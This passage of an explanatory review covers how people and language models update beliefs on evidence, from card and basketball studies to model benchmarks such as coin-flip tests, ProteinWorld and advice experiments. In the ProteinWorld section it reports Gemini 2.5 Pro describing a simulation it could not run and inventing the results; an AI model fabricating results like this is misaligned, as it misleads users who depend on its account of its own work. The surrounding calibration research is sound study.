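Augenblick and colleagues filled the gap with a version of the bookbag task that used two decks of cards. The computer chose a deck at random and showed participants the suit of one card. The share of diamonds and spades in the decks set the strength of the evidence, which took 16 values from 0.02 to 3.00 in log-odds, meaning that the suit pointed to the correct deck from just over 50% to 95% of the time. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward totals that made the exact answer hard to work out. The 500 participants each saw 12 cards and had a chance of a bonus that depended on how accurate their answers were.

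Almost everyone updated in the right direction, and stronger evidence produced larger updates on average, but the updates grew too slowly as the evidence got stronger. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two thirds as strong. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve in which the evidence weight equals 0.88 × S^(−0.24), where S is the warranted update in log-odds. The weight equals 1, the correct value, when the evidence is 64% accurate. The table gives the weights from this curve and the answers they imply for someone who starts at 50%.

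| Accuracy of the evidence | Warranted update in log-odds | Fitted evidence weight | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.90 | 51.9% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.29 | 56.5% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.09 | 60.9% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 68.5% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.73 | 83.2% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.68 | 88.1% |

In each row, the exact answer equals the accuracy of the evidence. Doubling the weight of very weak evidence produces an error of less than one percentage point, while underweighting evidence that is 95% accurate produces an error of seven points. Over-updating on weak evidence would matter more if someone received a lot of such evidence and made the same error each time.

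When the two decks had identical contents, so that the card gave no information about which deck it came from, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%. A preference for reacting regardless of the evidence therefore does not explain the result.

A second study with 500 people also varied the prior. Participants chose among two, three or four equally likely decks, so the first deck had a prior of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The pattern was the same, with the switch at an accuracy of 68%. The fitted prior weight was 0.94, which indicates slight base-rate neglect, and this neglect appeared only when the evidence was strong. That weight is well above those Kawada and Kellis fitted to language models, but the card-study participants read their prior on the screen, while the models had to rely on their own first view of a problem.

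### The basketball study

Tasks with card decks resemble exam questions, and people might reason differently about something they know well. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 basketball fans to judge who would win a hypothetical professional game. Each sequence started with 2 minutes and 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters and one team leading by one point or five. The fans saw the leading team's calculated chance of winning, learned whether the next shot went in, and then gave a new probability. They did this for four possessions in each quarter.

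A basket late in the game is stronger evidence about the winner than the same basket early on, because the other team has less time to respond. Augenblick and colleagues used a public calculator based on past games to determine how much each event should change fans' beliefs about who would win. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of the weight they deserved, switching from over-updating to under-updating around the third quarter. This standard is less certain than the one in the card studies because the calculator's probabilities are estimates, but the researchers also built simpler calculators and got very similar probabilities.

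The curve fitted to the fans' answers is steeper. It crosses 1 at a warranted update of about 0.21 in log-odds, equivalent to a source with 55% accuracy, compared with 64% and 68% in the card studies. The switching point therefore depends on the task, so the 64% figure should not be applied to other settings. The general pattern may extend well beyond the laboratory, since Augenblick and colleagues also found it in betting and options market prices.

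### Why people might shrink towards a middling update

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that people know which way a piece of evidence points but can only roughly judge its strength. Someone who hears that a candidate did well in a poll knows that the candidate's chances have improved, but not by how much. If they have no idea how strong the evidence is, they should make a middling update every time, which will be too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. Someone with a rough idea of the strength will do better, but should still move their estimate of it towards the middle because it might be wrong.

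In the mathematical version, both the true strengths and the errors in judging them follow log-normal distributions. A person who combines the rough estimate correctly with their expectations will, on average, perceive a strength of

k × S^β, where β = (variance of true log strength) / (variance of true log strength + variance of the error)

If people judged strength perfectly, β would be 1 and the bias would disappear. The estimate from the first card study was 0.76, so doubling the true strength multiplied the perceived strength by 1.69. In the basketball study β was 0.41, so the same doubling multiplied perceived strength by only 1.33.

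The bias should therefore be larger in people whose estimates are noisier. Nobody can observe that noise directly, so Augenblick and colleagues used several indirect measures. The bias was larger in participants whose answers varied more from question to question, in early rounds, and in participants who did badly on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. It was also larger in those who said they were less sure of their answers, though this result was statistically weak.

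Someone who is unsure even which way the evidence points should keep their belief closer to where it started, and will then usually under-update however strong the evidence is. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have proposed a similar account. Augenblick and colleagues say little about how people come to expect evidence of a particular strength, so their theory can't predict how strong evidence must be in a new task before people switch from over-updating to under-updating.

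### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

The strength of the evidence cannot fully explain why people over-update or under-update, because the same people respond differently to the same evidence when the question changes. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told participants about a firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation around both figures. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good (an inference) and, in a separate part of the experiment, the growth they expected next month (a forecast).

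The correct answers to the two questions are the same number. For example, suppose the two types of firm are equally common, monthly growth has a standard deviation of 100, and the observed growth is 100. The firm then has about a 62% chance of being good, so its expected growth is about 0.62 × 100 + 0.38 × 0 = 62. But participants answered the two questions differently.

| | Moved too little | Moved too far |
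|---|---|---|
| Probability that the firm is good | 61% of answers | 24% of answers |
| Expected growth next month | 40% of answers | 53% of answers |

Participants could do the arithmetic that links the questions when they were given it separately. Showing them their own inference answers while they made the forecasts hardly changed the gap, so they probably weren't basing their forecasts on those answers. Many used shortcuts instead. In 30% of inference answers, they left the probability at the prior. In 21% of forecasts, they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if they were now certain what kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the growth figure they had just seen.

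Fan and colleagues propose that people rely on whichever number on the screen most resembles the quantity they have to report. Forecasts are growth figures and inferences are probabilities, so the growth figures people see influence their forecasts more than their inferences. To test this, they reworded the problem. The gap narrowed when the inference question looked more like the growth figures, and it disappeared when the forecast question looked less like them. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the rewording left the underlying problem unchanged.

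### More than two possibilities

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, used bags of coloured balls, as in the classic experiment, but varied the number of possible states from 2 to 11 by changing how many kinds of bag there were. With two equally likely bags, people generally under-updated, as in the older studies. With three, most participants over-updated at every signal strength tested, and the over-updating grew steadily as the number of bags rose to 11.

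Ba and colleagues explain this with two stages. First, people cannot keep every possibility in mind, so they focus on the one that the evidence most suggests. After an asset's price rises, for example, they think mainly of the best kind of asset. This has the same effect as counting the evidence more than once, like an evidence weight above 1. Second, people process the evidence imprecisely, which pushes them toward responding too weakly.

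If an asset is equally likely to be any of five kinds, whose prices rise with probability 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, one price rise should increase the probability that it is the best kind from 20% to 28%, and the chance that the price rises next time from 50% to 54%. Someone who counted that rise twice would reach 36% and 57%, unless something else made them update less. Ba and colleagues expect people to under-update when there are only the best and worst kinds, because the imprecision outweighs the effect of attention, and to over-update when there are five, because attention then has the larger effect.

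Attention tracking showed that participants focused overwhelmingly on the state that the evidence most suggested. Restricting their attention made them over-update more. In a five-state version that drew attention to a state more or less at random, participants under-updated on average, so the number of states alone does not determine whether people over-update or under-update.

### Where the explanations disagree

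Both Augenblick and colleagues and Ba and colleagues can explain the switch from over-updating to under-updating when there are two states, but they differ over whether imprecision alone is enough. Ba and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 by how much of the predictable variation in people's answers they captured beyond Bayes' rule. Imprecision alone scored 1.00 in simple problems but 0.36 in complex ones, while the two-stage model scored 1.00 and 0.92. Imprecision alone also predicts that people will give too little probability to the most strongly suggested state, but they did not. This counts against imprecision as a complete explanation, although Augenblick and colleagues worked out their theory only for two states and regard the two sets of results as complementary.

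Fan and colleagues' participants saw the same evidence for both questions, about a firm with two possible states, so neither the strength of the evidence nor the number of states can explain the gap between their answers. But similarity between numbers would not by itself predict a switch between over-updating and under-updating at a particular strength of evidence. Several causes probably operate at once, and an experiment that varied strength, the number of states and the type of question together would show how much each contributes.

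It is also unclear how much weight people give their priors. In two-state problems with unequal priors, Ba and colleagues found that people over-updated on surprising evidence and under-updated on expected evidence. They also found nearly three times as many moves in the wrong direction after expected evidence as after surprising evidence. A prior weight well below 1 would produce the same pattern, as in the table of three priors above. But the card and basketball studies also used unequal priors and found prior weights close to 1.

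### Taking advice

Advice is another kind of evidence. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise their own. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the change in the participant's estimate divided by the difference between the two original estimates. Someone who first guesses that a city is 100 km away, hears 200 km and settles on 130 km has given the advice a weight of 30%.

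When given advice, people commonly stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One proposed explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's.

A low weight is not necessarily an error. If the two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the warranted weight is

(own error variance) / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

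An equally accurate adviser warrants a weight of 50%, so the person who moved 30% of the way has an update ratio of 0.6. If the adviser's typical error is twice the person's, the warranted weight is 20% and the same move has a ratio of 1.5. The weight of advice is therefore a poor measure of the update's quality unless the experimenter also knows how accurate both parties are.

Averages can also hide what individuals do. A mean weight of 30% on advice could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward it, or from 30% of people adopting it outright and the rest ignoring it. Anyone who measures how a model responds to advice should look at the distribution of weights before fitting a single number.

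### Consequences for tests of models

A test should use evidence of widely varying strength. A model that responded exactly like the participants in the first card study would have an update ratio of 1.29 for evidence that is 55% accurate and 0.68 for evidence that is 95% accurate. The average of the two is 0.99, which looks almost perfect. If the test used only evidence that is at least 70% accurate, the same model would seem to always under-update. The experimenter should report the ratio separately for each strength, or fit a curve like the one above.

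Measuring the response to weak evidence requires precise readings of a model's confidence. Evidence that is 55% accurate should move a model from 50% to 55%, and a model that overweighted it as much as people do would reach 56.5%. Rounding to the nearest 5% would hide the difference. Uninformative evidence, like the card from identical decks, is also worth including. Nearly all participants ignored that card, whereas Gemma 3 12B often switched to the answer of an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss.

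The prior should vary separately from the evidence, with each strength of evidence paired with priors both below and above 50%. A test that uses only 50% priors cannot detect base-rate neglect, and one that always pairs strong evidence with a low prior cannot separate the weight a model gives the prior from the weight it gives the evidence. The number of answer options and the form of the question should also vary. People switched between over-updating and under-updating when a third possibility was added and when they had to make a forecast instead of an inference, so a model's update ratio on two-option questions may not hold for four-option ones.

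Where the correct posterior is known, the experimenter should score the model against it and report the human results alongside for comparison. Human answers are the wrong target because a model that matched the card players would treat 95% accurate evidence as if it were 88% accurate, and one that matched the forecasters would often treat a single month's growth as proof.

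## Tests in which the correct posterior can be computed

A tester who writes the rules that generate the evidence can calculate exactly what a Bayesian should believe after each piece of it. The bookbag experiments with people used this method, and researchers have built similar tests for language models using coins, film ratings, invented proteins and poker hands. The tester chooses the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, and the probability of every observation in each state. A program picks a true state and generates observations from it. After each observation, the tester elicits the model's probabilities and compares them with the posterior from Bayes' rule. Researchers also train models on such posteriors, for example in a flight-recommendation task.

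### Distances from the correct posterior

The simplest measure is absolute error, the difference between the model's probability and the correct one, ignoring the sign. Total variation distance extends this to several possibilities. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

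sum over all possibilities of: correct probability × ln(correct probability / model's probability)

It is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if the model gives 0% to something that is still possible, so testers usually replace zeros with a very small number.

Absolute error, total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence don't show whether the model moved too far or not far enough. In the worked case, the prior is 80% and the correct posterior is 63%. A model that ignores the source stays at 80%, while a model that moves twice as many percentage points as it should ends at 46%. The absolute error and the total variation distance are 0.17 for both models. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.077 for the first and 0.058 for the second, but a tester can't tell the direction of the error from either value. The tester should also report the signed error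 or the update ratio.

### How the right size depends on the prior

Suppose a coin has landed heads 8 times in 10 flips. The probability of heads on the next flip depends on what the observer thought about the coin beforehand. Statisticians usually describe such a prior with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k heads in n flips, the probability of heads is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

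so the parameters work like a heads and b tails that the observer has already seen. Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior from the earlier coin example and gives 9/12, or 75%. Beta(50,50) represents a strong belief that the coin is close to fair, and gives 58/110, or 53%.

Both observers started at 50% and followed Bayes' rule exactly, but the one with the uniform prior updated by 1.10 in log-odds and the one with the strong prior by 0.11. A model that moves from 50% to 65% has updated by 0.62. Its update ratio is 0.56 under the uniform prior and 5.7 under the strong one, so the same answer could be a clear under-update or a very large over-update. If a test measures the size of updates, its prompt has to include the prior.

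Language models also have their own priors. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that models gave to the next word after phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Base models, which have not had instruction tuning, gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different rate. Showing the models actual flips worked better than stating the rate. Three flips improved the predictions significantly, although 100 flips did not remove the error completely.

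Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating, but one of their results also suggests a problem with the updating. They fitted a rule that multiplies the earlier counts of heads and tails by a constant before adding each new flip. The constant should be 1 for a coin whose bias never changes, but it ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.88, so all the past flips together never count for more than about eight flips. For the instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, which limits the total to about two. A better prior would not correct this discounting. However, the flips in this experiment switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, so an observer who suspected a change would have been right to discount the older ones.

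### Coins and film ratings in BayesBench

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Two of the benchmark's four environments have exact posteriors.

In the coin environment, the model sees 100 flips, one per message, of a coin that lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each flip, it gets the running totals of heads and tails and has to predict the next flip by answering A or B. Its estimate is the probability it gives to the letter that stands for heads, averaged over two versions of the prompt, one where A means heads and one where B does. All the models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models'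 often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

Samanta and colleagues compare the models with a Bayesian who has a uniform prior, but they tell the models only that the coin has "an unknown bias". The small models' caution could be reasonable under a different prior. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the uniform prior gives 74.5%, but Beta(50,50), which is concentrated near 50%, gives 62.5%. The larger models' overshooting is harder to justify with a different prior, because any Beta prior centred on 50% gives an answer between 50% and the observed share of heads.

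The average error also depended on how the flips were divided among messages. For the smallest Qwen model, it was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten flips per message and 18 with all 100 in a single message. The division affected the larger models less.

In the film environment, the model uses a user's ratings of 50 films to infer which of four types of viewer the user is and to predict their rating of another film. The prompt gives the share of users who belong to each type and each type's average rating of the 50 films. In the main version, codes replace the titles and genres, so the model cannot use what it knows about the films. The table shows the average total variation distance from the correct posterior for the type of viewer and for the predicted rating.

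| Model | Viewer type | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Larger models were generally better at identifying the type of viewer but worse at predicting the distribution of ratings. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the models can infer a hidden state without reliably using it. Several models predicted the rating more accurately when the prompt named the type they had themselves judged most likely. This directly supports the conclusion, because it shows that they had not fully used that inference before.

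The size of the gap is less certain. The Bayesian reference uses information about how each type tends to rate the film in question, but the prompt leaves this out, so a model could identify the viewer's type perfectly and still give the wrong distribution of ratings. Larger models may also put most of their probability on a single rating, which increases their distance from the reference even if that rating is the best guess.

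The other two environments use ordinary language, so there is no exact posterior. In one, models judge whether the writer of a Reddit post was at fault in a social conflict. They assigned a lower probability of fault when a simulated writer told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts in neutral form. In the other, simulated patients describe their symptoms accurately, exaggerate them, play them down or insist on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true reporting style, but they did not reliably use this estimate to judge how urgent the case was.

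### Whether the probability of "heads" is a belief or a choice

Someone who has to predict one flip of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should predict heads. If a model answers this way, it will give the token for heads a probability near 100% even if it has correctly estimated the coin's bias. The overshooting in the coin environment could therefore occur because the model is choosing the likelier answer, rather than because it has overestimated the bias.

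Instruction-tuned models often behave this way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. For OLMo 2, an open model, the average total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of three later training stages, reaching 0.44. All seven models in the coin environment were instruction-tuned.

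Li and colleagues showed models a record of 64 coin tosses and measured their beliefs in two ways. They read the token probability that the next toss would be heads and, separately, the number of heads the model expected in the next 100 tosses. Under a uniform prior, both answers should rise by 0.97 percentage points for each additional percentage point of heads in the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the expected number rose by exactly that much, but the token probability rose by 1.38 points. A tester who read only the token probability would conclude that this model over-updates.

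Llama 3.1 8B showed a different pattern. Its token probability rose by 0.74 points, but its expected number rose by only 0.02, so it hardly used the record when it had to state a number. So neither reading is always better. A coin test should include both, and overshooting that appears only in the token probabilities is weak evidence of over-updating.

Some tests ask the model directly for a choice. In *Generalized Kuhn Poker*, a card game with three players and 20 cards, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asks the model to name the card that an opponent most likely holds. A model that gives one card a probability of 8% and the other 18 about 5% each should name the same card as a model that gives it 90%, so a single reply does not measure the size of the update.

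### How much earlier evidence counts against new evidence

Li and colleagues also developed a measure that does not depend on the prior. They show the model a record of tosses, add 16 new ones, and ask for an estimate. By varying the share of heads in both sets, they measure how strongly the estimate responds to each. The number of new tosses that the old record is worth is then

number of new tosses × (response to the old record / response to the new tosses)

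With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior has a response of 64/82 to the old tosses and 16/82 to the new ones. Under a Beta(50,50) prior, the responses are 64/180 and 16/180. The ratio is 4 in both cases, so the old record counts as 4 × 16 = 64 tosses, which is the correct number.

When nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters answered without reasoning, a list of 64 outcomes was worth between 20 and 53 new tosses. A summary of the same outcomes, such as "32 heads and 32 tails", was worth between 9 and 151, even though it contains all the information that a Bayesian needs. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The wording of the question also affected the result. In the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, the summary was worth 9 tosses when the question asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, and 25 when it asked for the probability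 of heads on the next toss.

These differences change how far we should expect a model's estimate to move. Suppose half of the first 64 tosses were heads and the next 16 include 12 heads. Under a uniform prior, the estimated probability of heads should rise from 50% to 55%. If the first 64 tosses count as only 20, it rises to 61%, and if they count as 151, it rises to 52%. The estimate before the new tosses is 50% in all three cases, so a test that stopped there would not detect the difference. The same kind of error could occur in systems that replace a long conversation with a summary, because the model may give the summary more or less weight than the original evidence.

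The problem mostly disappeared when models reasoned in writing. Three of the open models wrote down the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of between 58 and 67 tosses, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight of about 64 tosses, although Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

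### Twenty questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues tested whether reasoning has the same effect in more complex problems. In ProteinWorld, a model has to identify a protein from the results of experiments. The proteins and experiments have invented names, so the model cannot recall the answers from training. The prompt gives the prior and all the probability distributions needed to calculate the posterior. Each of the five worlds in the main test has eight types of protein and six experiments.

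One example with four proteins shows the effect of reasoning. Each protein starts with a probability of 25%, and an experiment then measures one property as −1.47. This result is 29 times as probable for the protein Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two. The correct posterior is therefore 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%, so it raised the odds of Xylocorein over Nebulase by a factor of only 1.8. With reasoning, it gave the correct answer to three decimal places.

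The same difference appeared in the full test. Without reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately, even though an exact formula existed. By the end of the experiments, they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it had a Kullback-Leibler divergence close to 0. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by a length limit. The models also kept checking correct results for thousands of tokens, which would take a lot of computation in a long series of updates.

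In the twenty-questions test, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. No external list gives the probability of each answer for each animal, so Filbry and colleagues calculate the reference posterior from the model's own judgments. The test therefore measures whether the model combines its judgments consistently. Reasoning improved consistency in all three models, and Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Some of the improvement may come from the elicitation method, because the testers used token probabilities when the models did not reason and the models' stated probabilities when they did.

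A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so the testers estimate it with many random simulations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, recognised that it needed to simulate too, but without access to code it described a simulation it could not run and invented the results. When the testers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that were still quite probable. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation. The table shows its answers in one case after two experiments.

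| | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | | 1.1 | 4.9 | below 0.01 |

Total variation distance is larger for the invented simulation, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is much larger for the answer with two zeros, so which wrong answer counts as worse depends on the distance used. Filbry and colleagues chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence because a scientist who wrongly rules out a hypothesis may never return to it, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of 0%. However, the divergence of 4.9 depends on their clipping value of one in a million, and would be 2.9 with a value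 of one in ten thousand.

### Poker hands and opponents' bets

In poker, a player may bet differently with a strong hand than with a weak one, so their actions are evidence that depends on their strategy. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain elicited 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, in a two-player game. They compared these beliefs with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and the other based on the cards and the opponent's actions.

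The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only posterior, which suggests that it made poor use of the opponent's actions, but the difference was small (0.014 in Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The model also gave very weak hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference.

The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the warranted updates was only about 0.06. Because the correlation was so low, dividing every update by the same factor would not correct them. Large updates that have little to do with the evidence can also leave the model's beliefs no closer to the posterior that accounts for the opponent's actions. That posterior is the right standard only if the model knows the opponent's strategy, which determines how strong the evidence from each bet is.

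### What these tests measure in models that can calculate

When a prompt gives the prior and the probability of each observation, a reasoning model can treat the test as a mathematics exercise. A good score shows that the model can apply Bayes' rule to the numbers it receives, but not that it would update correctly in a conversation that isn't framed as a probability problem.

The tests remain useful for models that answer without reasoning, which is often cheaper and faster. They can also reveal whether a model responds differently to the same evidence when it is presented as a list, a summary or a series of messages. GPT-6 Sol's results show that some recent models still do. For problems without an exact formula, the tests can check whether a model uses the tools it has and reports when it lacks the ones it needs.

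These tests don't require the model to judge how strong the evidence is, which is usually the hardest step outside the laboratory. A user might mention that a supplier missed a delivery without saying how much more likely this would be if the supplier were going bankrupt. Suppose a missed delivery is twice as likely in that case, and the prior probability of bankruptcy is 10%. The correct posterior is 18%. A model that judges it to be ten times as likely will reach 53%, even if it calculates correctly. ProteinWorld cannot detect this error because the prompt supplies the probabilities. The Reddit posts and medical cases require the model to judge evidence in ordinary language, but they have no exact posterior to show how large the update should be.

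## Updating on what a user or another source says

Most of the evidence in an ordinary conversation is a statement from a person or a document, and it almost never comes with a likelihood ratio. When a user objects to an answer, the model has to estimate how much evidence the objection provides. Jhang notes that research on sources has mostly examined which of two conflicting answers a model chooses, so there are fewer measurements of how much its confidence changes.

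### The strength of a statement

The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 80% and the user objects. This user objects to 90% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. The likelihood ratio for the answer being right is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, which lowers the odds from 4 to 2.67 and the probability to 73%. The user's silence would be stronger evidence than the objection, because this user lets 40% of right answers pass but only 10% of wrong ones. The table compares this user with three others.

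| User | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Belief after an objection | Belief after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects often | 90% | 60% | 73% | 94% |
| Always asks "Are you sure?" | 100% | 100% | 80% | does not occur |
| Knows the subject well | 90% | 10% | 31% | 97% |
| Holds a common misconception | 40% | 60% | 86% | 73% |

If a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question gives the model no information about whether an answer is right, so a model that was 80% confident should stay at 80%. If a user has a misconception that makes them object more often to right answers than to wrong ones, their objection should make the model more confident. In practice, the model doesn't know how often a user objects to right and wrong answers, and has to guess from what the user says and seems to know. If the user gives an argument, the model can also evaluate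 it directly, since its strength need not depend on who makes it.

A second-hand report is weaker evidence than the observation behind it. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the bookbag task in which a reporter draws a chip and announces its colour, truthfully 80% of the time. If 70% of the chips in the first urn and 30% in the second are red, seeing a red chip should raise the model's log-odds for the first urn by 0.85. The reporter says "red" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 for the first urn and 0.38 for the second, so a report of "red" should raise the log-odds by 0.49. Even if the first urn held only red chips and the second held none, the report should raise them by no more than ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Similarly, a user's reliability limits how much the model can learn from the user's account of a study, however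 good the study is.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

The city experiment by Kumaran and colleagues removes the guesswork, because the prompt states how accurate the adviser is. It has 36 conditions, which combine three choices:

- The adviser opposes the model's first answer, supports it, or has its answer blanked out.
- The adviser's stated accuracy is 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.
- The model can see its own first answer, or the prompt replaces that answer with "xx".

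Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in every condition. It changed its answer in 13% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 33% when it was hidden. The table separates these averages by type of advice and compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. (The 12% follows from the other figures.)

| Advice | First answer | Answers changed | Final confidence compared with the ideal |
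|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | hidden | 85% | 30 points too low |
| Opposing | visible | 39% | 9 points too high |
| Blank | hidden | about 12% | correct on average |
| Blank | visible | 0% | 21 points too high |
| Supporting | hidden | almost 0% | 5 points too high |
| Supporting | visible | 0% | 9 points too high |

The earlier ratios of 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for supporting advice come from tests where the model's first answer was hidden. In those tests, opposing advice moved the model much too far. Seeing its own answer made the model more confident, although the answer gave it no new information. These two errors partly cancel in an ordinary conversation, where the earlier answer is visible. After subtracting the effect of the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues still found a ratio of 2.0 for opposing advice.

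The cancellation can be almost complete. When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 3.40 for opposing advice and 1.26 for supporting advice. When its answer was visible, its final confidence after opposing advice was within one point of the ideal on average. A tester who used only ordinary conversations would conclude that this model handles criticism very well. GPT-4o had similar ratios to the 12B model (2.44 and 1.08), but seeing its answer helped it much less, and its final confidence after opposing advice was still 25 points too low.

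In further experiments, the effect of showing the answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another language model. The answer changed in 33% of cases when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. Simple copying does not explain the effect. On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, Gemma 3 12B changed a visible answer in 9% of cases when it was the model's own and in 75% when the experimenters had substituted a wrong one.

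These models date from 2024 and 2025, and there seems to be no direct repeat on newer frontier models yet. The closest result is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which reports that six recent open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score reduced the overconfidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) reaches a related conclusion about the confidence models state in words.

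### When the warranted change is close to zero

The figure of 2.58 is an average of ratios calculated separately for each trial from changes in probability. Such an average depends heavily on the trials that warrant little change. The table shows why, using a model that starts at 80% and receives opposing advice.

| Adviser's accuracy | Warranted fall | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | undefined |
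| 60% | 7 points | 11.0 |
| 70% | 17 points | 4.8 |
| 80% | 30 points | 2.7 |
| 90% | 49 points | 1.6 |
| 100% | 80 points | 1.0 |

A model that always abandoned its answer completely would score 11.0 with the weakest useful adviser and a perfect 1.0 with an infallible one, so its average would depend on how many trials of each kind the experiment included. Kumaran and colleagues say their average covers all adviser accuracies. These include 50%, where the ratio divides by zero, so a replication should state how it treats those trials.

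Averaging the ratio of observed to warranted change can be misleading even with only two trials. Suppose a model's confidence falls by 17 points in one trial, when 17 are warranted, and by 5 points in another, when an adviser with 51% accuracy warrants only 0.65. The ratios are 1.0 and 7.7, and their average is 4.4. Dividing the total observed change by the total warranted change gives 1.2, and fitting a line through the origin by least squares gives a slope of 1.0. All three calculations are correct, but the average ratio mostly reflects the second trial, while the slope mostly reflects the first.

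Studies of how people take advice have the same problem when the adviser's estimate is close to the participant's own, because dividing the participant's change by a small gap gives an unstable ratio. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes small gaps, limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1, and also reports a pooled regression, which gives more weight to rounds with large gaps. Limiting the ratio to 1 would be a mistake in a test of models, because it would hide all over-updating. It is better to report a pooled slope for each level of accuracy and the raw change for uninformative advice.

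A ceiling also affects the comparison between opposing and supporting advice. When an adviser with 75% accuracy supports an answer the model holds at 80%, the model's confidence should rise by 12 points and can rise by at most 20, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.6. If the same adviser disagrees, the ratio can reach 3.5. The ceiling may therefore hide over-updating on supporting advice, and the asymmetry may be smaller than the ratios of 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for supporting advice suggest. Computing the ratios in log-odds would reduce this problem.

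### The same false claim from different sources

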